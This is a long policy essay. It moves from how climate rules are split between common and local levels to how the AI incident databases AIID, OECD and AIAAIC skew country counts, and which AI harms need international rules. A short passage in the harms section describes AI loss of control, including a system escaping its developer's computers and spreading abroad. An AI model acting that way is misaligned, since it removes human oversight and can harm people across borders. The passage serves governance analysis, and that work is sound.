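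In *The surprisingly inexpensive cost of state-driven emission control strategies*, Peng, Iyer and colleagues (2021) estimated the cost of meeting a national emissions target when some American states make more effort than others. They let the strictness of state policies vary by more than a factor of three. For a wide range of targets, the national cost was only about a tenth higher than under a uniform policy.

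Trade between states explains much of this. A state with strict rules can buy clean electricity or advanced biofuels from a state that produces them cheaply, so the cuts still happen where they cost less. Uneven rules might add more to costs in countries that trade less electricity. The comparison also takes the national target as given. It suggests that states can divide the cuts unequally at little extra cost, but not that the cuts will add up to the right total if each state chooses its own target.

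In Peng and colleagues' model, local variation costs only a tenth more than uniformity. That could be worth it if variation allows experiments or makes a policy politically possible. The cited works give good support for a common carbon price with local additions, but they do not show that places should cut their own emissions more because they are warming faster.

### What governments have agreed

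Governments have never adopted a worldwide carbon price with payments to the countries that would lose from it. Their agreements have instead moved between common and national rules.

Under the UN climate convention of 1992, all parties promised to take measures against emissions, and industrialised countries also accepted the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels. Wiener and Felgenhauer link this division to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". The parties also set a shared objective of preventing dangerous interference with the climate, but did not say what level of greenhouse gases would be dangerous.

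The European Union and the United States also disagreed over what to count. The EU at first wanted to cover only carbon dioxide from energy, while the United States wanted to cover all greenhouse gases and the forests that absorb carbon. The United States argued that a narrow measure encourages countries to replace emissions of one gas with emissions of another. If a country switches from coal to natural gas, for example, its carbon dioxide emissions fall, but methane leaks may rise. The convention took the broader approach.

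The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 went further towards a common rule, but only for some countries. It gave industrialised countries binding emissions limits for 2008–2012, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels. Developing countries, including China and India, had no such limits. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 reversed the arrangement. Nearly every country takes part, but each chooses the size of its own cuts and submits a new pledge every five years. They share a temperature goal, reporting rules and the timetable for pledges. Even with this flexibility, the United States, a large emitter, left for the second time in January 2026.

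Global greenhouse gas emissions reached 57.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2024, 2.3% more than the year before, according to the UN Environment Programme. The Paris Agreement's goal is to keep warming well below 2°C, but the programme estimated in 2025 that the world would warm by 2.3–2.5°C this century if countries kept all their pledges, and by about 2.8°C under existing policies.

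This is roughly what the two-country example predicts, since targets countries choose separately add up to too little. The test is imperfect because no one can observe what emissions would have been without the agreements. Kyoto also shows that a common rule may achieve less than weaker pledges if large emitters reject or escape the rule but accept the pledges.

### Starting from many places

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom thought it was a mistake to wait for a global agreement. She favoured a polycentric approach, in which cities, regions, countries and international bodies all act at once. Many emissions cuts also bring local benefits, such as cleaner air and lower fuel bills. People find it easier to trust and monitor one another in smaller groups, and many separate attempts give governments more to learn from. Ostrom did not think local action would be enough, and she acknowledged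 that leakage and free riding were problems.

In the soot example, local benefits help, but not enough. If soot does $10 of harm in country A, A has reason to set a price of $40 instead of $30 when acting alone, which is still far below $110.

Karatayev, Vasconcelos and colleagues modelled a similar idea in *A well-timed switch from local to global agreements accelerates climate change mitigation* (2020). In their simulation, players in several regions decide whether to pay for emissions cuts, and tend to copy successful choices. Once enough players in a region make cuts, they can penalise those who do not. A global agreement works the same way but needs enough support across all regions.

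Attempts to start with a global agreement failed because too few players supported it. Regional agreements succeeded one by one, after a local disaster or a popular movement had raised support. Compared with regional agreements alone, switching to a global agreement once regional ones were common doubled mitigation by year 60 and halved the time until 80% of countries had committed to cuts. The switch could work before half the regions had joined.

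This gives some theoretical support to Gadea Rivas and Gonzalo's remark that effective regional agreements are easier to reach than global ones. However, the model is abstract, and its results depend on members being able to punish outsiders, which governments have rarely done over climate policy. The model also supports regional rules first and global ones later more than it supports a permanent division of tasks between the two levels.

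### Why adaptation is not purely local

Oates's theorem gives good reason to let towns choose their own sea walls, but it doesn't settle who should pay for them. A poor coastal country may need a wall largely because of other countries' emissions and be unable to afford one.

International agreements have covered adaptation since the 1992 climate convention, which called for policies that include it. The Paris Agreement set a global goal of strengthening countries' ability to adapt. At the Glasgow climate conference in 2021, governments urged rich countries to at least double their adaptation finance for developing countries from 2019 levels by 2025. The 2025 conference in Belém called for efforts to at least triple such finance by 2035.

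Knowledge is another common element. Once scientists improve a sea-level forecast, every coastal town can use it, so it would be wasteful for each to pay for its own. Oates similarly wants the central government to support research and provide information on pollution, even where local governments should set the standards. The common part of adaptation is therefore mostly money and information, and each place chooses its own measures.

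### Five conditions for the split

The economics and the climate record suggest five conditions under which a common component plus local elements is the right design. The list is an inference from this evidence, and none of the works discussed here sets it out:

1. The harm has a shared cause that adds up across borders. Carbon dioxide fits, because only the total matters and no country controls it alone.
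2. Local responses leave other places' exposure unchanged. A city's heat plan meets this condition. A flood barrier that pushes water towards a neighbour does not, and the two places need to agree on it.
3. There is a common yardstick. Governments convert greenhouse gases into tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which lets them add up emissions and compare one country's cuts with another's.
4. The record of differences does not depend on the rules themselves. A thermometer in Madrid gives the same reading whatever Spanish law requires. If a stricter law automatically raised the recorded temperature, the record would be a poor guide to how strict the law should be.
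5. The differences last long enough to design for. A sea wall takes years to plan and may stand for decades. The warming patterns that Gadea Rivas and Gonzalo measured come from 70 years of data, although Spain's changed type within that period. If the pattern changed every year, a law based on last year's map would be out of date before it took effect.

The common rule depends mainly on the problem having a shared cause and on a common way to measure each jurisdiction's efforts. Jurisdictions can usually decide alone when there is no shared cause, as with tap water. If they lack a common measure, they can still agree on procedures, such as warning one another, but they will struggle to judge whether each is doing enough.

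The other three conditions concern the local elements. If local responses affect other places, those places need a say in them. If the recorded differences come from the rules or soon disappear, governments should not use them to set the strictness of each place's rules.

Common and local rules can also have other justifications. A race to the bottom may justify a common minimum standard even where no harm crosses a border. Jurisdictions may want different rules because their incomes, costs or values differ, even if they suffer the same harm. Meeting the five conditions also does not guarantee that governments will agree. Climate change meets them fairly well, and there is still no common carbon price.

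## Do AI incidents differ between countries, or only the reporting of them?

AI incidents almost certainly differ between countries, if only because people in some countries use AI far more than people in others. But the public records can't show how large the differences are. They are mostly news stories, and most of those are in English, so a country's total depends on how often someone notices a harm, links it to an AI system and writes about it.

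Two of the conditions for the split are that there is a common measure and that recorded differences between countries do not depend on the rules. Temperature readings meet both conditions, but counts of AI incidents currently meet neither.

### How three databases collect incidents

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on people to send in articles. Human editors then decide whether each article describes a distinct incident. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in articles about incidents they happen to read about, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to search in other languages.

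The OECD's monitor relies on a news platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. Another model then uses three articles from different outlets to write a summary and identify the country. The OECD introduced this method in November 2024 and set out to reclassify older entries with it.

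AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also reviews submissions from the public but has a wider scope. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, point out that it lists smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre and industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre. They argue that neither belongs in a list of AI incidents, since no AI application caused the harm.

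| | AIID | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what selects cases | Editors, from submissions | Language models, from a news feed | Reviewers, from submissions |
| What it includes | Alleged harms and near harms | Incidents and hazards, labelled separately | Incidents and controversies |
| Recent total | ID numbers up to 1618 (end of July 2026) | About 17,629 (mid-September 2026) | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues (September 2024) |
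| Country information | No location field | Label written by a language model | Country of origin or of main effect |

The totals grow quickly. In spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AIID, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor. The newer AIID figure comes from Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, and the newer OECD figure comes from the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* itself.

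### What counts as one incident

The OECD's monitor has about 11 times as many entries as the AIID, but many of them are hazards rather than actual harm, and a warning can be enough to count as a hazard. In September 2026 the monitor listed a speech by China's minister of state security as a hazard in China, and a study about over-reliance on chatbots as a hazard in Spain. Two entries dated 12 September both covered statements by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI in favour of slower AI development.

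The software also tends to split long-running stories. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD says later articles are likely to appear as separate events. A death, the lawsuit that follows and the settlement could therefore become three entries.

Mengesha and colleagues searched for American cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. In the OECD's monitor, they found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general trends, only one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

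In the AIID, by contrast, one entry can stand for thousands of cases. The same search found 12 matching entries for 2025, together representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Two entries accounted for almost all of these cases, and one was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

Incidents of very different sizes also count equally. In one AIID entry, scammers used a fake image of a missing puppy to ask a Florida couple for a vet's fee. In another, an earthquake alert system reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people in Turkey. Agarwal and Nene found that neither the AIID nor AIAAIC had a field for severity. The OECD's monitor has one, but a language model fills it in from news articles.

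Unlike temperatures, AI incidents have no agreed scale on which researchers could calculate quantiles. A country could have fewer incidents than another and still suffer more harm.

Researchers can reduce some of these problems by applying one definition to all three databases. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) removed hazards, merged duplicates and treated later lawsuits as part of the original incident. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, of which 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC and 6,129 only from the OECD's monitor. This method makes the counting more consistent, but it still leaves out incidents that all three databases missed.

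### A record centred on a few countries

AIAAIC offers the clearest breakdown by country. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) analysed the 905 incidents in AIAAIC as of May 2024. The United States had 424 of them, the United Kingdom 59 and China 53. Together, the three accounted for 59%, which the paper rounds to 60%. India had 21, about a third as many as the United Kingdom, although its population is about 20 times as large.

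Some of that gap may reflect real differences in AI use. But AIAAIC's country field can refer to where an incident originated, where it mainly had effects, or both. If a Californian company's chatbot misleads people in Kenya, AIAAIC could list the incident under "USA". The American total therefore partly reflects where AI companies are based.

The AIID has a similar slant. Of the eight news sites that supplied the most reports in May 2024, seven were British or American and the other was Reuters, an international agency that publishes in English. Four named people had submitted about half of all incidents. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined the 962 incidents in the database in March 2025 and found that almost all the media reports were in English. They warn that such data usually reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur.

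A country's recorded incidents can increase when someone searches harder for them, as happened with Kosovo. Reports of fake election videos there led Atherton, who writes the AIID's roundups, to work backwards through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 incidents the database added between May and July 2026 came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton cautions that such clusters partly reflect what the database researched and do not measure how often harm occurs.

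Without the search, most of those incidents would probably have remained unknown outside Kosovo. Other countries with few entries may have just as many unrecorded cases. For the same reason, the growth of the whole database is hard to interpret. It added 148 ID numbers in those three months, compared with 108 in the three months to January, according to Atherton's earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), but some of the additions were old cases.

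### How small gaps in reporting become large ones

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass to enter a public database:

1. Detection: the harm occurs and someone is able to detect it.
2. Attribution: someone recognises it as an AI failure.
3. Recording: someone creates a record, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
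6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition.

A fatal crash of a self-driving car in the United States passes all six easily. Mengesha and colleagues contrast such a crash with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to pursue a case, and no journalist covers it. The lender eventually replaces the model, and nobody identifies the pattern.

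Companies rarely report AI incidents themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 incidents against companies' filings with the US securities regulator and found that the companies had reported only 33 (1.7%).

The biases at the six filters "compound multiplicatively", because each filter acts only on the incidents that passed the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of incidents pass each filter in one country and 60% in another. The first country would record 53% of its incidents (0.9⁶) and the second 5% (0.6⁶). The first country's pass rate is only 1.5 times as high at each filter, but its recorded share is about 11 times as high after all six.

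### Two invented countries with the same harm

Suppose countries A and B each have 200 AI incidents a year. Country A has many technology reporters and records 50% of its incidents. Country B has few and records 5%. Country A then passes a law that requires companies to report incidents, and its recorded share rises to 80%.

| | Actual incidents | Share recorded | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country B | 200 | 5% | 10 |
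| Country A before the law | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| Country A after the law | 200 | 80% | 160 |
| Country A if the law also prevents a quarter of incidents | 150 | 80% | 120 |

Before the law, country A appears to have ten times as many incidents as country B, although the true numbers are equal. The law raises A's count by 60% without any increase in harm. If the law also prevents a quarter of all incidents, the count still rises by 20%.

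Governments that treated these counts as the actual number of incidents could draw the wrong conclusions. Country A might repeal a law that works, and Country B might decide that it does not need one. Country B's count would stay low, which would keep seeming to support its decision.

Something similar has happened with cybersecurity. American companies must tell investors about important risks, and researchers once found that those that disclosed cybersecurity risks were more likely to suffer breaches later. In 2011 the securities regulator issued guidance intended to improve disclosure. Companies then began to disclose such risks regardless of their exposure, which made disclosure a weaker predictor of later breaches, according to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite.

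Knowing the recorded share would still not show how dangerous AI is in each country, since more use also brings more incidents. Mengesha and colleagues separate three things that a raw count mixes together. As a formula:

count(i, t) = exposure(i, t) × harm rate(i, t) × share recorded(i, t)

For country i in year t, exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as conversations with a chatbot. The harm rate is the number of incidents per opportunity.

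Their study of chatbots and self-harm illustrates the difference. They estimate that Americans had about 4 million conversations in 2024 in which they sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of the total fell from about 60% to 33%. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots.

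### Two large studies that did not compare countries

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor. They classified the incidents by kind of harm and kind of failure, but not by country or region. They say their figures "should not be read as global" because the sources are mainly in English.

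Jiao and colleagues also did not record how each incident became public, so their data do not distinguish a court filing from a school's complaint or a newspaper investigation. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a type of harm appears often because it is common or because one channel is good at exposing it. Sexualised images and sexual exploitation make up 447 of the 1,331 incidents. Jiao and colleagues warn that slower harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, are probably undercounted because they rarely produce a single event to report.

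Allmendinger and colleagues instead asked whether companies had told investors about a type of risk before it caused harm. For half of their 1,901 incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing.

This sample is even less suitable for comparing countries, because it includes only incidents involving companies that file with the US securities regulator. This requirement excluded 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents, including those that involved only private companies such as OpenAI. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the remaining incidents.

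The selection also changed the mix of harms. Deliberate misuse makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 selected, often because nobody had identified a company behind the misuse. If scams are more common in one country and product failures in another, such a sample would make the country with more scams look safer than it is.

### What a factor analysis would need

In principle, researchers could estimate a common factor structure, the model behind the climate proposal, for AI incidents. They would need:

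- the place where each harm occurred, separate from the provider's home country;
- one rule for deciding what counts as a single incident;
- the use of AI in each country over time;
- the share of incidents that each country records, or good evidence that this share is stable;
- enough incidents in each country to distinguish a trend from chance.

The last requirement alone would exclude most countries. The 9,001 incidents amount to about 70 a month worldwide, or four or five a year per country if spread evenly over 190 countries. A country averaging four independent incidents a year would have two or fewer, or six or more, in nearly half of all years by chance alone. The incidents are actually spread very unevenly, so many countries would have almost none.

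If researchers ran the analysis anyway, they could take logarithms to turn the three multiplied parts of a count into a sum, which suits a factor model. But the shared factor would include anything that changed in many countries at once, such as wider use of AI or a wave of news about it. It could also include the OECD's change of method in November 2024. A country's loading, meaning how strongly it follows the shared factor, might mostly reflect how closely its press covers AI.

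The X-ray example shows why a shared factor would be hard to interpret. If the faulty update harms patients in several countries in the same month, those countries' incident counts rise together and the model correctly finds a shared factor, since one product caused all the harm. But the counts could look the same if hospitals in each country had bought different local products that month and each had failed for its own reasons, or if the only change was that journalists everywhere had started to investigate hospital software.

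A worldwide fault could also look like a local problem if newspapers in only one country reported the deaths.

To tell these cases apart, investigators need to know which product failed, and preferably which version. Agarwal and Nene found that neither the AIID nor AIAAIC has a field for the version. A hospital inspector who knew that all the affected hospitals had installed the same update would learn more about the cause than a researcher with ten years of national incident counts.

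### Why thermometers do better

Temperature records have errors too. Stations move or close, and cities grow around them. But these errors are easier to deal with.

A count of zero AI incidents can mean that none happened or that nobody reported them. In temperature records, a station that stops reporting leaves a visible gap, so researchers can exclude it, as Gadea Rivas and Gonzalo did. A thermometer that always reads half a degree too high still gives the right trend, and its error has nothing to do with climate law.

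Bias also does less damage to incident data when it is stable. If country B always records 5% of its incidents and its count rises from 10 to 15, the true number has risen by half. Mengesha and colleagues therefore trust trends more than totals, as long as the measurement method stays fixed. But new laws, special searches and new software change the recorded share at different times in different countries.

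The amount of AI news also affects incident counts. The OECD notes on its monitor's website that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This does not prove that AI has become safer, since product launches and company profits may have attracted more coverage. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) therefore presents the data as media coverage and tracks how attention shifts between 14 themes.

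### What biased records can still show

Even a biased record can establish that a kind of harm exists. Students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to create fake nude images of classmates, and reports from a New Jersey high school describe the same kind of abuse. Even without knowing which country has more such cases, a government can see that schools in both may need a way to respond.

Records can also show how a type of harm unfolds. Richards and colleagues found that neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of the AIID's incidents, and that 80% of those incidents involved deepfakes. These percentages may not hold worldwide, but when neither party is known, a regulator may have nobody to fine.

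Counts also provide lower bounds. Mengesha and colleagues think under-reporting is so widespread that even the count from a database with some duplicates is probably a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm. A minimum can justify action. For example, ten confirmed deaths from a medical product are a reason to investigate, whatever the true total is.

However, we cannot rank countries by lower bounds. If country A has at least 100 incidents and country B has at least 10, B may still have more. The present databases are therefore best used to find out what can go wrong, and are a poor basis for deciding how strict each country's rules should be.

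### What mandatory reports and surveys could add

Existing reporting laws cover only some AI systems and harms. A wider duty to report would make incident records depend less on journalists, especially for failures that only a company can see. Jiao and colleagues propose standard fields for incidents involving children, such as the child's age range and whether the child used the system or only appeared in its output. If countries also recorded the product, version and place of harm in the same way, investigators could trace the same fault across borders.

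The number of mandatory reports would still depend on each country's rules. A country with high fines for failing to report would probably receive more reports than one that never checks. To compare how often incidents occur in the two countries, researchers need a second source of incident data that the law does not affect.

Epidemiologists sometimes estimate the total number of cases by comparing two incomplete lists. If one list has 100 cases, another has 50 and 25 appear on both, the second list contains a quarter of the first. Assuming it also contains a quarter of all cases, the total is 50 ÷ 0.25, or 200. This works only if appearing on one list does not make a case more likely to appear on the other. The AIID and the OECD's monitor probably don't meet this condition because both rely heavily on the same news. Their overlap would be too large, which would make the estimate too low.

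Surveys are more promising for common harms. Researchers could ask random samples of people in each country the same questions, such as whether anyone has made a fake sexual image of them. If they estimated from a survey that country B had about 200 incidents, and the database contained 10, the recorded share would be about 5%. Repeating the survey in country A after its reporting law took effect would show whether the rise in recorded incidents from 100 to 160 came from more harm or better records.

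Surveys work badly for rare harms and for harms that victims cannot recognise. If something happens to one person in 100,000, a survey of 2,000 people has about a 2% chance of including a victim. Someone who is refused a bank loan may not know that an AI system was involved. Mandatory reports suit rare, severe failures better. For private harms, such as those in chatbot conversations, Mengesha and colleagues recommend data from the companies that run the systems. Such data would also help to measure exposure if companies published it by country.

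## Which AI harms call for common rules, and which for local ones?

The way an AI harm arises can show whether it needs common rules, but existing incident counts cannot. The case for a common rule is strongest when lax rules in one country can cause harm in another whose government cannot easily prevent it. The theft of a dangerous AI model fits this description, but a biased credit score usually does not. Many products can cause both kinds of harm, so sorting harms by cause works better than sorting them by product.

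### Four reasons for international rules

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, assessed nine areas of AI policy. They looked for four reasons for governments to cooperate:

- cross-border externalities, which are spillovers between countries;
- regulatory arbitrage, in which companies move to countries with looser rules;
- uneven governance capacity, because some governments lack the money or experts to regulate AI well;
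- interoperability, because incompatible national standards can divide markets and weaken safety measures.

| Policy area | What it involves | Benefit of international rules |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-provider oversight | Supervising companies that supply computing power for AI | Strong |
| Content provenance | Recording where an image, video or text came from | Strong |
| Model evaluations | Testing what a model can do and how it fails | Strong |
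| Incident monitoring | Collecting and analysing reports of harm | Strong |
| Risk management protocols | Setting procedures for finding and reducing risks | Strong |
| Data privacy | Protecting personal information | Lower or mixed |
| Data provenance | Recording where training data came from | Lower or mixed |
| Chip distribution | Controlling who can obtain advanced AI chips | Lower or mixed |
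| Bias mitigation | Reducing unfair treatment of groups of people | Lower or mixed |

*What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the partner organisations, recommends national rules or less international coordination for the last four areas.

Only the first of the four reasons requires harm to cross a border, so the others can justify a common rule even when every incident is domestic. In the X-ray case, a country with no experts in medical software could rely on a test that the six countries share. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of shared technical standards, points out that the same AI system may count as low risk in one country and high risk in another. The provider then has to repeat its assessments, even if the system never harms anyone abroad.

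The nine areas are also mostly tools, and one tool can work against several harms. A model evaluation can test whether a model helps hackers or whether it treats men and women differently. Dennis and colleagues find strong benefits for evaluations but not for bias mitigation, so it is unclear how far countries should share tests for bias. Governments have to look at the harms themselves to decide.

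### What coordination costs

Bengio and colleagues list the same four problems as consequences of weak international coordination. Stephen Clare worked on both publications, so their list is not independent confirmation.

They also describe the drawbacks of coordination. International rules limit national sovereignty and leave less room for regulatory experiments. Countries with different priorities and values may negotiate for years, and the resulting rules may poorly fit a particular country's culture, economy or institutions.

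Delay in updating rules is a serious problem because AI changes quickly. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers can now also improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it works on an answer, which such a threshold does not count. One country can amend an outdated threshold through its own legislature, but 50 countries that had written it into a treaty would have to negotiate the change.

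### Seven harms compared

The table sorts seven harms by what causes them. The sorting is an inference, and every harm has some part that belongs at the other level.

| Harm | Main level | What a common rule could address | What each country can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft or release of dangerous model weights | Common | Weak security at any developer | Protection of likely targets |
| AI-aided cyberattack | Common | Model safeguards, pursuit of attackers abroad | Backups and repair |
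| Loss of control | Common | Testing and containment by developers | Limits on which decisions AI may make |
| Driverless car crashes | Local | Faulty software across a whole fleet | Road rules, permits, emergency services |
| Wrong voting information | Local | Faulty chatbots, foreign campaigns | Correct information, election law |
| Biased credit scoring | Local | A flawed product sold in many countries | Discrimination law, supervision of lenders |
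| Telecom network faults | Local | Defective equipment from a worldwide supplier | Network settings, service standards |

A model's **weights** are the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, but Bernardi and colleagues report that Meta's Llama model leaked online one week after the company made it available to researchers on request.

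Some AI companies have promised to protect their model weights from criminal gangs and disloyal staff, while others have made no public commitment. Research that Bengio and colleagues cite suggests AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

The harm from carbon dioxide depends on total emissions, but a single leak is enough to let a model's weights spread. If eleven countries have equally capable models and one secures its weights poorly, the other ten cannot make up for it by being careful. This favours a common minimum standard for security. The standard would bind few countries at first, since the United States produced 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 and China 24.2%.

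A common rule on deliberately releasing model weights would be harder to agree on. Published weights spread just as widely as stolen ones, and nobody can recall them. But publication helps outside researchers examine models and smaller companies compete, and governments may weigh these benefits differently.

Cyberattacks cross borders even more obviously. An attacker in one country can use a model from a second country against a power station in a third. The third country can better protect its power stations, but it cannot arrest the attacker or repair the model's safeguards. Defensive work can also help users abroad. In 2025, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown software flaws, reportedly stopped attackers from exploiting such a flaw.

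Loss of control means AI systems act without effective human oversight. It could happen suddenly, if a system escaped from a developer's computers and spread abroad. Bernardi and colleagues describe a gradual version, in which companies, ministries and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems more efficient. They do not estimate how likely this is.

Gradual delegation of decisions to AI is a weaker case for common rules than a sudden escape by an AI, because each country can decide which of its own decisions need a human. For example, a 2023 US bill would have required human oversight of nuclear launches. But a government could weaken such limits if it expects rivals to delegate more and act faster.

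The response to an escape could also cause harm across borders. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that societies need to prepare for the harm that an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure would cause. If one country shuts down a data centre that also runs hospital software in another, some of the harm falls on patients abroad.

### Harms that mostly stay local

A driverless car has to cope with local roads, weather and traffic rules, and its crashes hurt people nearby. Ball (2025) tentatively concludes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that existing law suits these vehicles reasonably well. A faulty update to a worldwide fleet would be more like the faulty X-ray update.

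Wrong voting information mainly harms one electorate. Local officials know the correct polling places and deadlines and can quickly publish a correction. In extreme cases a country can rerun an election, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done. If a foreign campaign is spreading the false information, local officials can still correct it but may need help from abroad to stop the people behind it.

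Credit scoring also looks mostly domestic, because the lender, the borrowers and the discrimination law usually belong to one country. What counts as bias depends partly on local facts, since a postcode may reveal a person's religion in one city but not in another.

In *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) propose rules specific to India's telecom sector. India has more than a billion telecom subscribers but no general AI law. Agarwal and Nene argue that countries in this position should add AI incident reporting to the laws that already govern each sector.

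Indian telecom operators are already subject to rules on cyberattacks and data breaches, but AI can disrupt a network without a cyberattack or a breach. An anti-spam filter may block legitimate calls. A program that manages network traffic may give some areas worse service, or gradually become less accurate as conditions change. The EU's threshold for a serious incident would also miss many such faults, because a disruption of infrastructure must be irreversible to count.

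Agarwal and Nene's definition of a telecom AI incident covers four kinds of event:

- disruption, degradation or manipulation of telecom functions;
- unauthorised access to network resources or data, or misuse of them;
- bias, vulnerabilities or unpredictable outcomes in automated processes;
- harm to people, property or the environment.

They propose that operators report high-risk failures in a standard form and that an existing government body manage the reports. This is practical for a country with capable telecom regulators and no AI regulator. But the third item in the definition is so broad that it could include an odd result that harmed nobody, so India's totals would not be comparable with those based on the OECD definition.

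Agarwal and Nene also warn that a few suppliers dominate the telecom equipment market, so one flaw could cause outages in many countries. They compare this risk to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which did not involve AI but disrupted airports worldwide.

### Why one product can need both kinds of rule

Because so many applications depend on a small number of general-purpose models, one fault can spread widely, as Bengio and colleagues warn.

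Suppose a bank in India, an election office in Brazil and a hospital in France all use the same model. If an update makes the model invent facts, all three may give people false information, and the developer can fix the fault for all of them. If the bank supplies the model with biased lending records, only its customers suffer, and the Indian regulator can deal with the bank.

Investigators can tell these cases apart by asking whether the harm would still have happened if another organisation had used the same version with proper care. If so, the fault probably lies with the provider, and other countries need to know about it. If not, the main remedy is probably local.

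This test has two limits. Models from different companies may share a weakness, because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways. Investigators who look at only one product could miss the pattern. A fault may also lie in the combination of product and use. If a model handles English well but Bengali badly, the developer could improve its Bengali, and an Indian bank could choose not to use it in that language.

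### When the victim and the company are in different countries

Local rules may not be enough for compensation, because the company that should pay may be abroad. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely implicated the mayor in a foreign bribery scandal. The claim did not go ahead, but it raised the questions of which country's courts should hear such a case and which law they should apply.

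Long supply chains make the problem harder. Tran describes a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from the United States. If the chatbot gives patients inaccurate advice, the local company's responsibility may be fairly clear, but the American developer's is not. Patients could win their case against the local company and still receive nothing if it has no money.

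Insurers have begun to offer cover for losses from chatbot errors. Such cover can work where victims are easy to identify and their losses are easy to calculate. It helps less in countries with weak insurance markets or courts, and it leaves open which country's law applies.

Other industries have dealt with similar gaps. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international schemes compensated people for vaccine injuries without requiring proof of fault, even in conflict zones. The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required nuclear reactor operators to buy private insurance and had the government guarantee larger losses. Tran considers a version for AI in which private insurers pay first, national funds cover further losses and countries jointly guarantee the rest.

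Ball's figures from the United States give some support to such schemes. Victims receive only about half of the money awarded in injury lawsuits, and the rest goes to legal and administrative costs. In the American vaccine injury programme, an estimated 85% goes to victims.

The main objection to public guarantees is that AI companies are mostly commercial. If taxpayers cover the losses while companies keep the profits, they have less reason to be careful. Tran therefore finds such guarantees harder to justify for AI than for vaccines, and does not propose a particular institution.

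A narrower agreement could avoid much of this dispute. Governments could agree on which courts may hear a claim and promise to enforce one another's judgments, while each country still set its own level of compensation.

### Which defences are local?

Bernardi and colleagues, who introduced the term "societal adaptation to advanced AI" in 2024, describe adaptation as a repeated cycle in which a society assesses the risks, chooses responses, then carries them out and measures their effects. They call a society resilient if it can do this well.

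Later work has tried to measure that ability. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, compare a country's circumstances with the risks of AI-aided cyberattacks and of chemical or biological attacks. They use three groups of indicators:

- vulnerability, such as heavy reliance on digital services;
- coping capacity, such as emergency services and stocks of medicine;
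- adaptive capacity, such as long-term training of cybersecurity specialists.

Defences against AI harms are mostly local, partly because the same model creates a larger risk in a country with outdated hospital computers and no cybersecurity staff than in a well-prepared one.

Gandhi and colleagues applied their framework to Australia using public data. They found that the country might benefit from better medical stockpiles and closer adherence to good cybersecurity practice across government. But they could not tell whether Australia was sufficiently prepared, because they had no agreed standard for adequate resilience and no comparable scores for other countries. Countries could usefully share the indicators, even though each would need different defences.

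Bengio and colleagues found hardly any research on how well defences against AI work, and noted that the right measures depend on geography, language and income. A campaign against AI scams, for example, has to use the languages people speak and describe the scams they are likely to meet.

Local defences also depend on one another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights continued to run late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. A hospital's preparations for a cyberattack may similarly depend on whether the local power and telephone companies have prepared. A city or national government is better placed to coordinate these preparations than an international AI body.

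Some defences are much less local:

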